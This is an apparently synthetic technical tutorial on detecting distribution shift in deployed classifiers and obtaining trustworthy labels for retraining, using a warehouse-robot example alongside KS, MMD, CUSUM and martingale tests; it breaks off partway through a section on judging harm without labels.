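# Detecting distribution shift in deployed classifiers and collecting trustworthy labels for retraining

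## What changes after deployment, and why true labels are scarce

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The model is often a classifier, a program that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam for an email, or pneumonia or no pneumonia for a chest X-ray. To build a classifier, developers collect examples, label each one with its correct class, and run a training procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match most of the labels. They keep some labelled examples out of training and use them to measure the error rate, which is the share of those examples the classifier gets wrong. This error rate is usually the basis for deciding whether the classifier is good enough to use.

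Source data are the labelled examples from the original setting, and deployment data are the mostly unlabelled inputs that the classifier receives in use. An error rate measured on source data carries over to deployment only as far as the two kinds of data are similar, and they can differ a lot. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven network designs on each of four large public collections of chest X-rays and tested every model on all four. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random image with a given finding above a random image without it, so 0.5 is chance. One network trained on images from a Spanish hospital scored 0.944 on new images from that hospital, 0.814 on a collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 0.646 on images from Stanford Hospital, and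 0.578 on intensive care images from a Boston hospital. The score fell on all three other collections, but the size of the drop varied widely, and nobody could have predicted it from the Spanish test score.

### A robot in a warehouse

The following example is invented and uses simple numbers. A robot carries goods around a warehouse and photographs the floor ahead. Its classifier sorts each patch of floor into free or blocked, and the robot drives over the free patches and around the blocked ones. Before the robot's first run, a worker walked to 1,000 patches in this home warehouse and noted whether something lay in the way. The developers then tested the classifier against the worker's notes.

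| | Flagged as blocked | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really blocked | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Really free | 47 | 893 | 940 |
| Total | 101 | 899 | 1,000 |

The classifier is right on 54 + 893 = 947 patches, or 94.7%, so its error rate is 5.3%. That accuracy is only 0.7 percentage points higher than the 94.0% a program would get by calling every patch free without looking at the photograph. The rows of the table are more informative. The classifier catches 90% of the obstacles and wrongly flags 5% of the bare floor. Because bare floor is so much more common, only 54 of its 101 flags (53%) mark a real obstacle. The six misses are more serious than the false flags, because any of them could mean a collision rather than a detour.

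### Three ways for the data to change

Write x for an input and y for its correct label. The joint distribution p(x,y) gives the frequency of every pair of input and label in the source data, and it splits into factors in two ways:

p(x,y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Here p(x) is how often each input occurs, and p(y|x) is how likely each label is given the input. In the other split, p(y) is how common each class is (0.06 for "blocked" at the home warehouse), and p(x|y) is how inputs are distributed within a class. We write q for the same quantities in deployment. A table in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists the standard kinds of shift, each of which changes one factor in a split and leaves the other unchanged.

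Covariate shift means that q(x) differs from p(x) while q(y|x) = p(y|x). Some inputs become more or less common, but the correct label for a given input stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. A parked car should still be labeled a parked car after dark, but the model may miss it because it was trained on few dark images.

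Label shift means that q(y) differs from p(y) while q(x|y) = p(x|y). The classes change in frequency, but the inputs within each class look the same. The usual example is a pandemic, in which more people are sick but their symptoms are the same as before. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, concludes that a patient with those symptoms is now more likely to have the disease. In the warehouse example, suppose a busy season doubles the obstacles to 120 per 1,000 patches without changing how obstacles or bare floor look. The classifier still flags 90% of the blocked patches and 5% of the free ones, which is 108 plus 44, or 152 flags. The probability that a flagged patch is blocked rises from 0.53 to 0.71, while the error rate rises only from 5.3% to 5.6%.

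Under concept shift, the correct label for the same input changes, so q(y|x) differs from p(y|x). In the textbook form, q(x) = p(x). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates this with a map of what people in different parts of the United States call a soft drink. Labels can also change over time. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* gives the example of a patchy pattern on a chest X-ray that used to be labeled bacterial pneumonia but might be labeled COVID-19 pneumonia after 2020. In the warehouse, a new site rule would be enough to cause concept shift. If a second site forbids the robot to cross cable covers, a patch that was free at the first site is blocked there, even if the photographs are identical.

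Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), nobody can tell covariate shift from label shift by the data alone. In the warehouse example, suppose the operator knows only that the robot now flags 152 of every 1,000 patches, up from 101, and treat the flag as the whole input. Under label shift, the class frequencies have changed and 120 patches are blocked, as calculated above. Under covariate shift, the input frequencies have changed, but the chance that a flagged or unflagged patch is blocked has not. In that case, 54/101 of the flagged patches and 6/899 of the unflagged ones are blocked, or about 87 in total. Both explanations fit the 152 flags exactly, but their estimates differ by 33 blocked patches.

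The definitions can overlap, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out. When the input fully determines the label, a class becoming more common changes both p(y) and p(x) but leaves p(x|y) and p(y|x) the same, so the change is both label shift and covariate shift. The paper therefore reserves the term covariate shift for cases in which the distribution of inputs within each class also changes.

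Hodge and colleagues list hardware and software faults among the causes of covariate shift, for instance a blurred camera or two software modules that disagree on Celsius and Fahrenheit. But a fault can also change the relation between input and label. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave, partly from their recorded activity. When a step that joins two database tables fails, the system records zero activity for people who are listening as much as ever. Zero recorded activity used to be a sign that a subscriber was about to leave, but now it often means that the subscriber's records are missing. Neither the subscribers nor the relation between their real activity and their leaving has changed. But the relation between *recorded* activity and leaving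 has changed, and in the recorded data that looks just like concept shift. A smear on the robot's lens could have the same effect, because a dark blob in the photograph would now be dirt where it used to be an obstacle.

A single odd input differs from all of these shifts, because a shift is a change in how often inputs occur and takes many inputs to detect. An odd input can appear on the first day at the original site, even if the distribution hasn't changed. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car built for Europe that encounters a Chinese traffic sign. That sign lies outside the car's operational design domain, the set of conditions for which the engineers made their safety argument. A rare European sign that appeared in only a handful of training images lies inside the domain, but the model may not have learned it. Either sign is a reason for caution about that one prediction,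 but not evidence that the mix of signs on the road has changed. A distribution can also shift without any odd inputs. For example, a second warehouse could have three times as many patches near loading doors, each of them ordinary by the first warehouse's standards.

### Why the labels are missing

Operators would have little trouble with any of this if deployment data came with labels, because a weekly count of mistakes would show any rise in the error rate. People prefer this approach, and *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, found that performance monitoring works primarily by comparing predictions with true labels. In a new environment, those labels are scarce for largely unrelated reasons.

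The most obvious reason true labels are scarce is the time they take to produce. *Automated Segmentation of Coronal Brain Tissue Slabs for 3D Neuropathology* (2025) timed the manual outlining of brain tissue slabs in 20 photographs. One slab took about three and a half minutes and a typical photograph of three slabs about ten, from which the paper estimates 214.9 hours for its 1,414 training images. *S-Chain* (2025), a medical image dataset, reports that a physician needed about five minutes per brain slice. At that rate, 12,000 slices would take a single reader 1,000 hours, but *S-Chain* gives 600 hours for three physicians, so these totals are rough. A funded project can do this much labeling once, but the operator of a deployed classifier has to repeat it at every new site and after every new shift.

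Often the label does not exist yet. Leest and colleagues mention fraud that is discovered only through a later chargeback, and loans that default months after they are made. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses a hospital model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days, so a survivor's label takes two weeks to arrive. Some labels never arrive because the decision prevents the outcome. For example, a bank does not find out whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

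*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) has a compact notation for this. The input at time step i has a label that becomes available at time oᵢ, which may be i itself, any later step, or infinity if the label never comes. The labelled examples on hand at time t are then

Sₜ = {(xᵢ, yᵢ) : i ≤ t and oᵢ ≤ t}

and every decision at time t about calibration or retraining has to rest on Sₜ. It follows that if labels always take d steps to arrive, and a shift began fewer than d steps ago, Sₜ does not contain a single labelled example from after the shift. The operator can calculate an error rate, but it is the error rate of the old world.

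*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates how label delays affect an alarm that goes off when precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, drops more than 5% below its baseline. When labels arrived instantly, the alarm went off soon after the model began to degrade, but with delays of months to years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, it never went off before the simulation ended. Statistical tests on the inputs did not make up for the late labels in this experiment, because they detected no change in the three features that mattered most to the predictions.

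Privacy rules are a third obstacle, though a less well documented one. Nguyen and colleagues warn, without discussing a particular rule, that indefinite access to training data with personal details might violate privacy regulations, and they built their monitor to run without that data. The same concern would also apply to deployment data, since an annotator cannot label a scan that the hospital had to delete after the prediction. Restricted access can also make existing labels hard to check, whether or not privacy is the reason. Software extracted the labels in the NIH chest X-ray collection from radiologists' written reports, and according to Rafferty and Rajan the reports are not public, so an outsider who doubts a label cannot check it against the report.

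Sometimes nobody is available to provide a true label. Other planets are the clearest case. *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026), a paper about how people construct reference labels, describes models that classify the terrain of Mars, which no geologist can visit to check. When data from a distant planet are scarce, researchers sometimes collect data at similar-looking sites on Earth, but it is unclear how far a label from an Earth desert holds on Mars. Search-and-rescue drones are a milder example, because people may well be nearby but busy with other work. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes drones that may have to monitor themselves on board, with little computing power and strict limits on response time.

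Money and patience solve most of these problems in principle. They do less when the experts disagree. Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, took 60 cases that 11 intensive-care consultants from one Glasgow hospital had each graded for severity on a five-point scale. A standard measure of agreement is kappa,

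κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ the share to expect by chance, so that 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. On the hospital's own cases kappa came to 0.383. The researchers then trained one classifier per consultant and ran all 11 on 2,600 records from a different intensive-care dataset, where kappa between the classifiers fell to 0.236. Sixty cases is a very small training set for five grades, and some of that second figure may come from its size. Still, all 11 classifiers learned from the same patients, and only the labels differed. A majority vote among the consultants, the usual way out, consistently gave suboptimal models.

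Labels can also mean different things at different sites, so even a carefully made label from one site may be no use at another. In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) argue that this is the main reason chest X-ray models perform poorly at new sites. When other teams relabelled some of the NIH images, their agreement with the original pneumonia labels was as low as 10% on the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of positive cases found. Models for an enlarged heart or for fluid around the lungs transferred well between institutions, while models for "infiltration" gave inverted predictions between the Spanish and the NIH images. Cohen and colleagues reason that changes in the images alone would not explain why more than half of the findings transferred well while the rest were so erratic.

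This argument is good, but it does not rule out differences in the images. Rafferty and Rajan trained a network to tell from the image alone which of the four collections an X-ray came from, and it was almost always right, so the images also differ a great deal between institutions. Some of the disagreement over NIH pneumonia labels may also come from errors by the software that read the reports, which tends to misread phrases like "no evidence of pneumonia". A hospital that adopts someone else's model probably faces both covariate shift and concept shift, and nobody has cleanly separated how much harm each causes. Either way, as Cohen and colleagues warn, a model retrained on local labels may just learn local labelling habits.

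### What makes a label ground truth

If experts disagree and definitions change, it is unclear what makes a label "true". The usual term for true labels is ground truth, which comes from remote sensing. Högberg and colleagues recount that people in that field have used it since the 1960s for what someone measured at ground level, as opposed to what someone else inferred from an image taken far above. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) defines ground truth more loosely, as the "value of the target variable for a particular item of labelled input data", with a note that this value need not match the real world.

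For practical purposes, ground truth is the label that the people responsible accept as correct, together with the procedure that establishes it. The procedure tends to get lost. Högberg and colleagues describe a widely used dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms whose makers labeled every mushroom of unknown edibility as poisonous. That rule is sensible for foraging, but the data no longer show which mushrooms were doubtful, and researchers have treated the labels as fact ever since. Similarly, in medicine, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) found in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* that labels captured experts' conclusions but not the know-how they use to handle uncertain cases.

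Choosing the classes is also part of the labeling procedure. One of the Mars models reached 74% accuracy with 14 terrain types. After its makers merged those types into five coarser ones, a new model reached 92%. Which set is right depends on what the map is for.

In the warehouse, ground truth is the judgment of a worker who walks to the patch and decides, under that site's rules, whether the robot could drive over it without touching anything. Workers can be wrong, and two might disagree about a loose sheet of plastic film. Their judgment still serves as ground truth because their mistakes have different causes from the classifier's. They do not rely on the photograph, so a shadow that fools the classifier is not especially likely to fool them.

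The classifier's own answers can't stand in for true labels. If an operator who is short of labels accepts its answers on the 1,000 home patches as the truth, the record will show 101 blocked patches when there were only 60, and an accuracy of 100%, because each answer is compared with itself. The recorded accuracy would be 100% at any other warehouse too, however badly the robot was doing. Keeping only the confident answers doesn't help, because the confidence comes from the same calculation on the same photograph and can be high when the answer is wrong. If the operator then retrains on the classifier's answers, the next classifier will be trained to reproduce the 47 false flags and six misses.

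Milder forms of the same mistake are common. Rafferty and Rajan point out that developers often test chest X-ray models only against labels from the same report-reading software that supplied the training labels. A model that has learned the software's errors is then marked correct when it repeats them.

### After an alarm

Suppose the robot has moved to a second warehouse, and a monitor watching its photographs raises an alarm. The operator first has to find out whether the floor or the camera has changed. Leest and colleagues note that a change in the population may call for retraining or recalibration, while a fault in the data calls for a repair, and that the two can look the same in the recorded inputs. A wrong guess also makes later estimates less accurate. In their streaming case, a method that assumes a changed population misjudged the classifier's F1 score by 0.01 on average (on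 a scale from 0 to 1) when the population really had changed. When a database join had failed instead, the method was off by 0.16, worse than the 0.09 error from assuming that nothing had happened.

If the floor really is different, the operator next needs to know whether the difference does harm. Nguyen and colleagues stress that some shifts degrade a model and others do not. An operator who retrains at every change in the light will waste a lot of effort. A shift is harmful if it raises the error rate above a tolerance, which the operator should set before the alarm, while nobody has a stake in the answer. Unlabelled photographs can hint at harm but cannot establish it on their own, so the operator has to decide how many true labels to pay for, and for which patches, to measure the damage.

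Collecting those labels takes time, and meanwhile the robot is in a building full of people and shelving. Someone has to decide whether it carries on as before, slows down, refers doubtful patches to a person, or stops.

Retraining comes only after this, and it requires several thousand labels. If a worker cannot walk to every patch, the labels could come from the robot's other sensors, its later views of the same spot, or another model. Each source produces different kinds of errors, so the operator has to check a sample of the new labels against ground truth before training on them. The operator then has to test the retrained classifier on patches from the new warehouse that were not used in training before deciding whether it replaces the old one.

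## Detecting that the inputs have changed

Before anyone labels a patch at the second warehouse, the operator can compare the new photographs with old ones using a two-sample test, which assesses whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same distribution. The test produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing has changed. The operator picks a limit in advance, often 5%, and treats any p-value below it as an alarm. For a single test, that limit is also the false-alarm rate. The power of the test is the probability that it raises an alarm when the data have shifted. Power depends on the size of the shift, the number of inputs, and a few choices the operator makes beforehand.

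### Setting up the comparison

The operator starts with a reference sample, a set of inputs that represents normal operation. Held-out source data are the natural choice. The classifier's own training examples are poorly suited because classifiers tend to be more confident on them than on new examples from the same distribution, and a test on the outputs would falsely register that difference as a shift.

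Most monitors reduce each photograph to a smaller set of numbers before comparing, because a photograph has thousands of pixel values and tests tend to lose power as the number of dimensions grows. These numbers can be learned features, which a neural network computes on the way to its answer, or the classifier's final outputs. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) warns that two-sample tests can give different results on different representations of the same data. In *Failing Loudly*, an influential experimental comparison of these methods, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2019) also point out that it is trivial to construct a shift in the inputs that leaves the compressed numbers unchanged, though they suspect such cases are very rare unless someone is trying to fool the monitor.

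The remaining choices are the test and the false-alarm rate. The 5% limit on false alarms is only a convention. An operator who can check an alarm by wiping a lens can tolerate more false alarms than one who has to stop a fleet.

### How the tests work

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares one number at a time, such as the average brightness of a patch. For every brightness level z, take the share of reference patches at or below z and the share of new patches at or below z. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

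D = max over z of |F_ref(z) − F_new(z)|

If 30% of the reference patches but 42% of the new ones are darker than some level, D is at least 0.12. With 2,000 reference patches and 1,000 new ones, chance alone produces a D above 0.053 only about 5% of the time, so 0.12 would raise an alarm.

Photographs have many features, and testing each one separately increases the chance of a false alarm. With 32 independent features, each tested at 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 81%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% limit by the number of features, so the monitor raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. This keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5% however the features are related. It also reduces the test's power, because the gap needed for an alarm rises from 0.053 to 0.073.

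Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features at once. It needs a kernel, a function k that measures how similar two inputs are. A common choice is k(a,b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 for very different ones. Then

MMD² = (average k between two old inputs) + (average k between two new inputs) − 2 × (average k between an old and a new input)

If nothing has changed, an old and a new patch are as similar on average as two old or two new ones, and the result is close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.60 between old patches, 0.62 between new ones and 0.55 between old and new, the result is 0.12. To test whether 0.12 is large, the operator pools all the patches, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates. The operator repeats this shuffle many times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that give 0.12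 or more. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses 1,000 shuffles of the reference data alone, so the threshold is ready before new data arrive. MMD is slow on large samples because the number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size.

Another test is to train a classifier to tell old data from new. The operator splits both samples in half, trains on the first halves, and measures accuracy on the second halves. If nothing has changed, the new classifier should do no better than chance. On 1,000 held-out patches, 500 from each site, chance gives an average of 500 right answers with a standard deviation of about 16, so 540 right answers would be 2.5 standard deviations above chance. Rafferty and Rajan's network that recognised which collection a chest X-ray came from was in effect such a test. The patches that the classifier most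 confidently assigns to the new site also show the operator what has changed. The method's drawback is that half of the data goes into training.

Black-box shift detection compares only the outputs of the classifier already in use. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, illustrate it with a pneumonia classifier that flags about 0.1% of patients for several months after August and then 5% in January. The classifier is the same, so the X-rays must have changed. Under label shift, the hit rate and the rate of false flags stay the same. If π is the share of blocked patches, the robot's classifier flags

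0.90π + 0.05(1 − π) = 0.05 + 0.85π

of all patches, so the share of flags changes exactly when π changes. The argument requires that no class appears in deployment that was absent from the source data, and that the classifier's confusion matrix (the table of true classes against predicted ones) is invertible. With two classes, this means only that the classifier flags blocked patches at a different rate from free ones. It can be inaccurate, but then the signal is weak. With a hit rate of 60% and a false-flag rate of 50%, a doubling of obstacles from 6% to 12% would raise the share of flags by 0.6 percentage points instead of 5.1.

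If the change is not label shift, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose that bad light at a new site makes the classifier catch only 30 of 60 obstacles and wrongly flag 71 of 940 free patches. It then flags 101 of 1,000 patches, the same rate as at the original site, so comparing flag rates does not reveal the change.

### The alarm at the second warehouse

The operator of the warehouse robot applies black-box shift detection to the flags. The reference sample is 2,000 patches from the home warehouse, of which the classifier flagged 202, the same 10.1% as in the labelled test. At the new site it flagged 140 of the first 1,000 patches, or 14.0%. Together that is 342 flags on 3,000 patches, or 11.4%, and the difference measured in standard errors is

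z = (0.140 − 0.101) / √(0.114 × 0.886 × (1/2,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 3.2

A difference this large, in either direction, would occur by chance about 0.15% of the time (p ≈ 0.0015). This is well below the 5% threshold, so the monitor raises an alarm.

The p-value is not the probability that the two warehouses are alike, and the alarm does not identify a cause. The calculation also assumes that all 3,000 patches are independent, but neighbouring patches in a photograph share the same light and often the same pallet. In the extreme case where patches come in groups of five that always get the same answer, the effective sample sizes are 400 and 200, z falls to 1.4, and there is no alarm.

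The operator can avoid this problem by picking patches from different photographs. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025), which simulates monitors at several clinical sites, instead computes its p-values from random shuffles, partly because deployment data may be correlated over time. Shuffling helps with small batches, but shuffling single observations also breaks up the correlation. To account for the correlation properly, the operator would have to shuffle whole photographs or whole runs.

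### How much data the tests need

Rabanser and colleagues tried these tests on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They altered the test images by adding noise, rotating and zooming, applying tiny perturbations designed to fool a classifier, or removing images of one class. They varied the strength of the changes and applied them to 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. Then they drew between 10 and 10,000 images from the altered set and tested them against unaltered ones at a 5% significance level. They averaged the results over five random splits of the data. The table shows how often each method detected a shift.

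| What the test compares | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities from the classifier (KS) | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels (KS) | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Features from an untrained network (MMD) | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Predicted classes only (chi-squared test) | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Accuracy of an old-versus-new classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

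Class probabilities worked best in almost every case, and most classifiers already produce them. Keeping only the predicted class, as the warehouse operator did, makes a test much less able to detect a shift.

Detection rates varied widely around these averages. Tests on class probabilities detected 54% of large shifts from 20 images but needed 10,000 images to detect 54% of small ones. They detected faint noise only 10% of the time even with 10,000 images. Lipton and colleagues designed their method for the case where images of one class are removed, yet the detection rate in that case was 7% with 200 images and 70% with 10,000. The theory guarantees that label shift changes the outputs, but not that the change is large.

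Newer comparisons mostly cover larger images and methods that score each image separately. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* trained networks on one collection of aerial photographs and used two others as deployment data. Tests on windows of 16, 32 and 64 images generally detected the shift more often as the window grew. The Cramér–von Mises test, a relative of the KS test, had high detection rates even with 16 images. These rates come only from shifted windows, so they don't measure how often the tests give false alarms. Six methods that score a single image at a time took 0.15 to 3.7 milliseconds per image, much faster than collecting a window, but reached an AUROC of only 0.71 to 0.77.

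A test on driving photographs gave a somewhat better figure, an AUROC of 82.83% for separating adverse conditions from normal ones, where 50% is chance. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues, 2026) starts with known normal images and a mixed pool of unlabelled ones, and sorts the pool step by step according to which images lie close together in feature space. The test scored single images, so it does not measure how soon a monitor would detect a change in the weather.

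Single-image scores are nearly useless by themselves for detecting subtler shifts. Gabetni and colleagues tested 14 existing methods that need no examples of the shift on a re-collected version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and the AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.59. However, a monitor can compare the scores of many images at once. If nothing had changed, the AUROC between 1,000 old and 1,000 new images would have a standard deviation of only about 0.013, so a value of 0.58 would be six standard deviations above the 0.5 expected by chance. This calculation assumes that the images are independent, which consecutive frames from a car are not.

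The comparisons differ on what to monitor. *Failing Loudly* found that class probabilities work best, but Gabetni and colleagues suggest that these often discard the subtle cues that reveal a shift. They found that features from the middle of a network worked better than features from near its end. For one competing method, the average AUROC was 0.91 with middle features and 0.82 with late ones. Part of the explanation for the disagreement may be that *Failing Loudly* tested whole samples, where ten informative class probabilities need a milder correction for multiple testing than hundreds of noisy values. An operator who doesn't know what kind of shift to expect could monitor both class probabilities and middle features, dividing the allowed false-alarm rate between them.

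### Testing every day

The calculations so far assume a single test, but a deployed monitor runs one every day. If the daily p-value threshold is 0.05 and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 independent tests is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. A Bonferroni correction for 30 days lowers the threshold to 0.0017, which the warehouse alarm, at 0.0015, would only just have met. This correction requires a fixed number of tests, so it doesn't suit a monitor with no planned end. Separate daily tests also don't combine evidence across days, so they can miss a weak shift that lasts for weeks.

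Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran five detectors for 30 simulated days on a standard income dataset with no shift. The population stability index, which is popular in credit scoring, raised an alarm on all 30 days with daily batches of 50, on 29 days with batches of 100, and on fewer than two days with batches of 200. The index sorts a feature into bins and adds up (q − p) ln(q/p), where p and q are the shares of old and new data in each bin. The usual threshold of 0.2 is the same for every batch size, but with ten bins and 50 observations, chance alone gives an average index of about 0.18.

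In the same experiment, the KS test raised a false alarm on fewer than one day in 30 and detected up to 90% of the days with a real shift, while MMD with default settings detected almost none. Singh shifted only one feature out of 14, which suits a test that looks at each feature separately. The study is poor evidence on the Bonferroni correction because its tables show identical false-alarm counts with and without it, whereas uncorrected tests on 14 independent features should raise false alarms on about half of all days.

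A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, carries evidence over from one input to the next. For each input, calculate the likelihood ratio λ, which is how much more probable that input is after the suspected shift than before it. Then update

Rₜ = max(1, Rₜ₋₁) × λₜ

and raise an alarm when R reaches a threshold A. (The sum in the name is a sum of logarithms.) Suppose the warehouse operator wants to detect a rise in flags from 10.1% to 14.0%. Each flagged patch multiplies R by 0.140/0.101 = 1.39, and each unflagged patch multiplies it by 0.860/0.899 = 0.957. At home, R tends to shrink, and the maximum in the formula stops it from building up a deficit. At the new site it grows by about 0.8% per patch and goes from 1 to 100 in roughly 600 patches.

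Evans and G'Sell (2021), in *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift*, use the classifier's probabilities instead of its flags. If the share of the positive class goes from π₀ to π₁, and the classifier gives an input the probability s of being positive, then under label shift

λ = s × π₁/π₀ + (1 − s) × (1 − π₁)/(1 − π₀)

The new share π₁ is usually unknown, so they average over a range of plausible values.

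A CUSUM's threshold, A, controls the average time until a false alarm. With A = 100, that average is at least 100 inputs, which a robot may process in minutes. With A = 100,000, the guaranteed average is a thousand times longer, while the detection delay in the warehouse example grows only from about 600 to about 1,500 patches. However, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) note in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* that this kind of guarantee allows a false alarm to be certain in the long run.

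Martingale tests limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. They work like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that each new input will be unusual, at odds that are fair if the input distribution hasn't changed. If it hasn't, the gambler's wealth is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. A monitor that raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often anyone checks it.

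*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a simple way to place the bets. Each new input gets a score for how unusual it is, and its rank among the earlier inputs is turned into a p-value, with small values for the most unusual inputs. Each bet then multiplies the gambler's wealth by a function of the p-value that averages 1 between 0 and 1, such as 2 − 2p. With this function, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the wealth by 1.8, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.2. Without a shift, every rank is equally likely, and the gambler gains nothing on average. When the change is large, the wealth can grow enormously, and in one experiment in *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) it reached about 10⁷⁰.

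*Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) presents a martingale test for robots. A small network receives one old and one new recording in random order and predicts which is newer. Without a shift, it is right half the time, however it was trained. The test bets on each prediction, starting with a wealth of 1. A correct prediction multiplies the wealth by 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54. The alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 100, which keeps the false-alarm rate to at most 1%. Thirteen correct predictions in a row are enough to trigger it. In tests with a simulated taxiing aircraft and a hardware robot, the method detected gradually worsening conditions up to 11 times as fast as an earlier martingale test. Each recording covers a whole run of the robot, so the test doesn't treat neighbouring frames as independent. However, because the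 bets have a fixed size, the wealth grows over time only if the network is right more than about 62% of the time, so a faint shift might never raise an alarm.

These tests also react more slowly when the shift comes after a long period of normal data, because a gambler who bets throughout that period tends to lose money and has to win it back after the shift. For one existing test, Liu and colleagues measured a median delay of 24 observations when the shift came immediately and 216 when it came after 4,000 normal observations. To reduce the delay, they divided the starting money among many gamblers who start betting at different times. On photographs that became corrupted after 8,000 clean ones, this cut the median delay from 245 images to 51. They also proved that the delay unavoidably depends to some extent on how long the normal period lasts.

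### Drift, seasons and bad references

None of these methods can make up for an unsuitable reference sample. The classical martingale test ranks each new input against a pool of earlier ones, then adds it to the pool. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) shows that after a shift, the changed inputs enter the pool and make later ones look less unusual. In the worst case, the shift is present from the first day. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) shows that the wealth then never grows, because there are no data from before the shift to compare with. This happens to a robot whose monitor starts with an empty pool on arrival at the second warehouse.

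Keeping the reference sample fixed solves that problem but creates a smaller one, because a finite sample never matches the true distribution perfectly. Over thousands of bets, a gambler could profit from the mismatch even without a shift. The tests that Liu and colleagues study therefore subtract a penalty from every bet, and the penalty is larger when the reference sample is small.

*Image Drift* (Fuccellaro, Simon and Zemmari, 2024) distinguishes abrupt, gradual, and recurrent drift, in the last of which the data alternate between two or more states. Gradual drift is hard to detect by comparing each day with the day before. Suppose the share of flagged patches at a warehouse rises by 0.1 percentage points a day, from 10.1% to 14.0% over 39 days, and the robot photographs 1,000 patches a day. The daily rise is less than a tenth of a standard error, so a day-to-day test will almost certainly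 miss the trend. But comparing the last day with the frozen home sample gives the same z of 3.2 as before.

A frozen reference causes problems when drift is recurrent. Evans and G'Sell's main example is dengue fever, which becomes more common in certain seasons and during outbreaks. If a clinic's reference sample comes from the quiet months, the monitor will raise an alarm every dengue season. The shift is real, but the clinic already knows about it, and the alarm could mask an unexpected outbreak. A reference sample from the whole year doesn't solve this, because no single week resembles the average of all weeks. It is better to compare new data with data from the same season in earlier years or, for a robot that works under skylights, from the same time of day, although this leaves a smaller reference sample for each comparison.

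Even a standard dataset can supply a bad reference. The official training and test sets of MNIST are supposed to be a random split, but Rabanser and colleagues detected a shift between them. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. A KS test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni limit of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, although the difference is barely visible and did not harm the classifier. Large samples make such alarms more common. With a million patches from each warehouse, flag rates of 10.1% and 10.2% would differ by 2.3 standard errors, enough to trigger an alarm at the 5% limit.

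## Judging without labels whether the change does harm

The alarm at the second warehouse means that the classifier now flags 140 patches in every 1,000 instead of 101. The flag rate alone doesn't show whether it also makes more mistakes. The new warehouse may have more obstacles, and the classifier may be working as well as before. Or the new warehouse may have no more obstacles than the old one, and glare from a polished floor may be making the classifier flag bare patches. The table shows the counts for 1,000 patches under each explanation.

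| | More obstacles | Glare |
|---|---|---|
| Really blocked | 106 | 60 |
| Obstacles flagged | 95 | 54 |
| Obstacles missed | 11 | 6 |
| Free patches flagged | 45 | 86 |
| Total flags | 140 | 140 |
| Accuracy | 94.4% | 90.8% |

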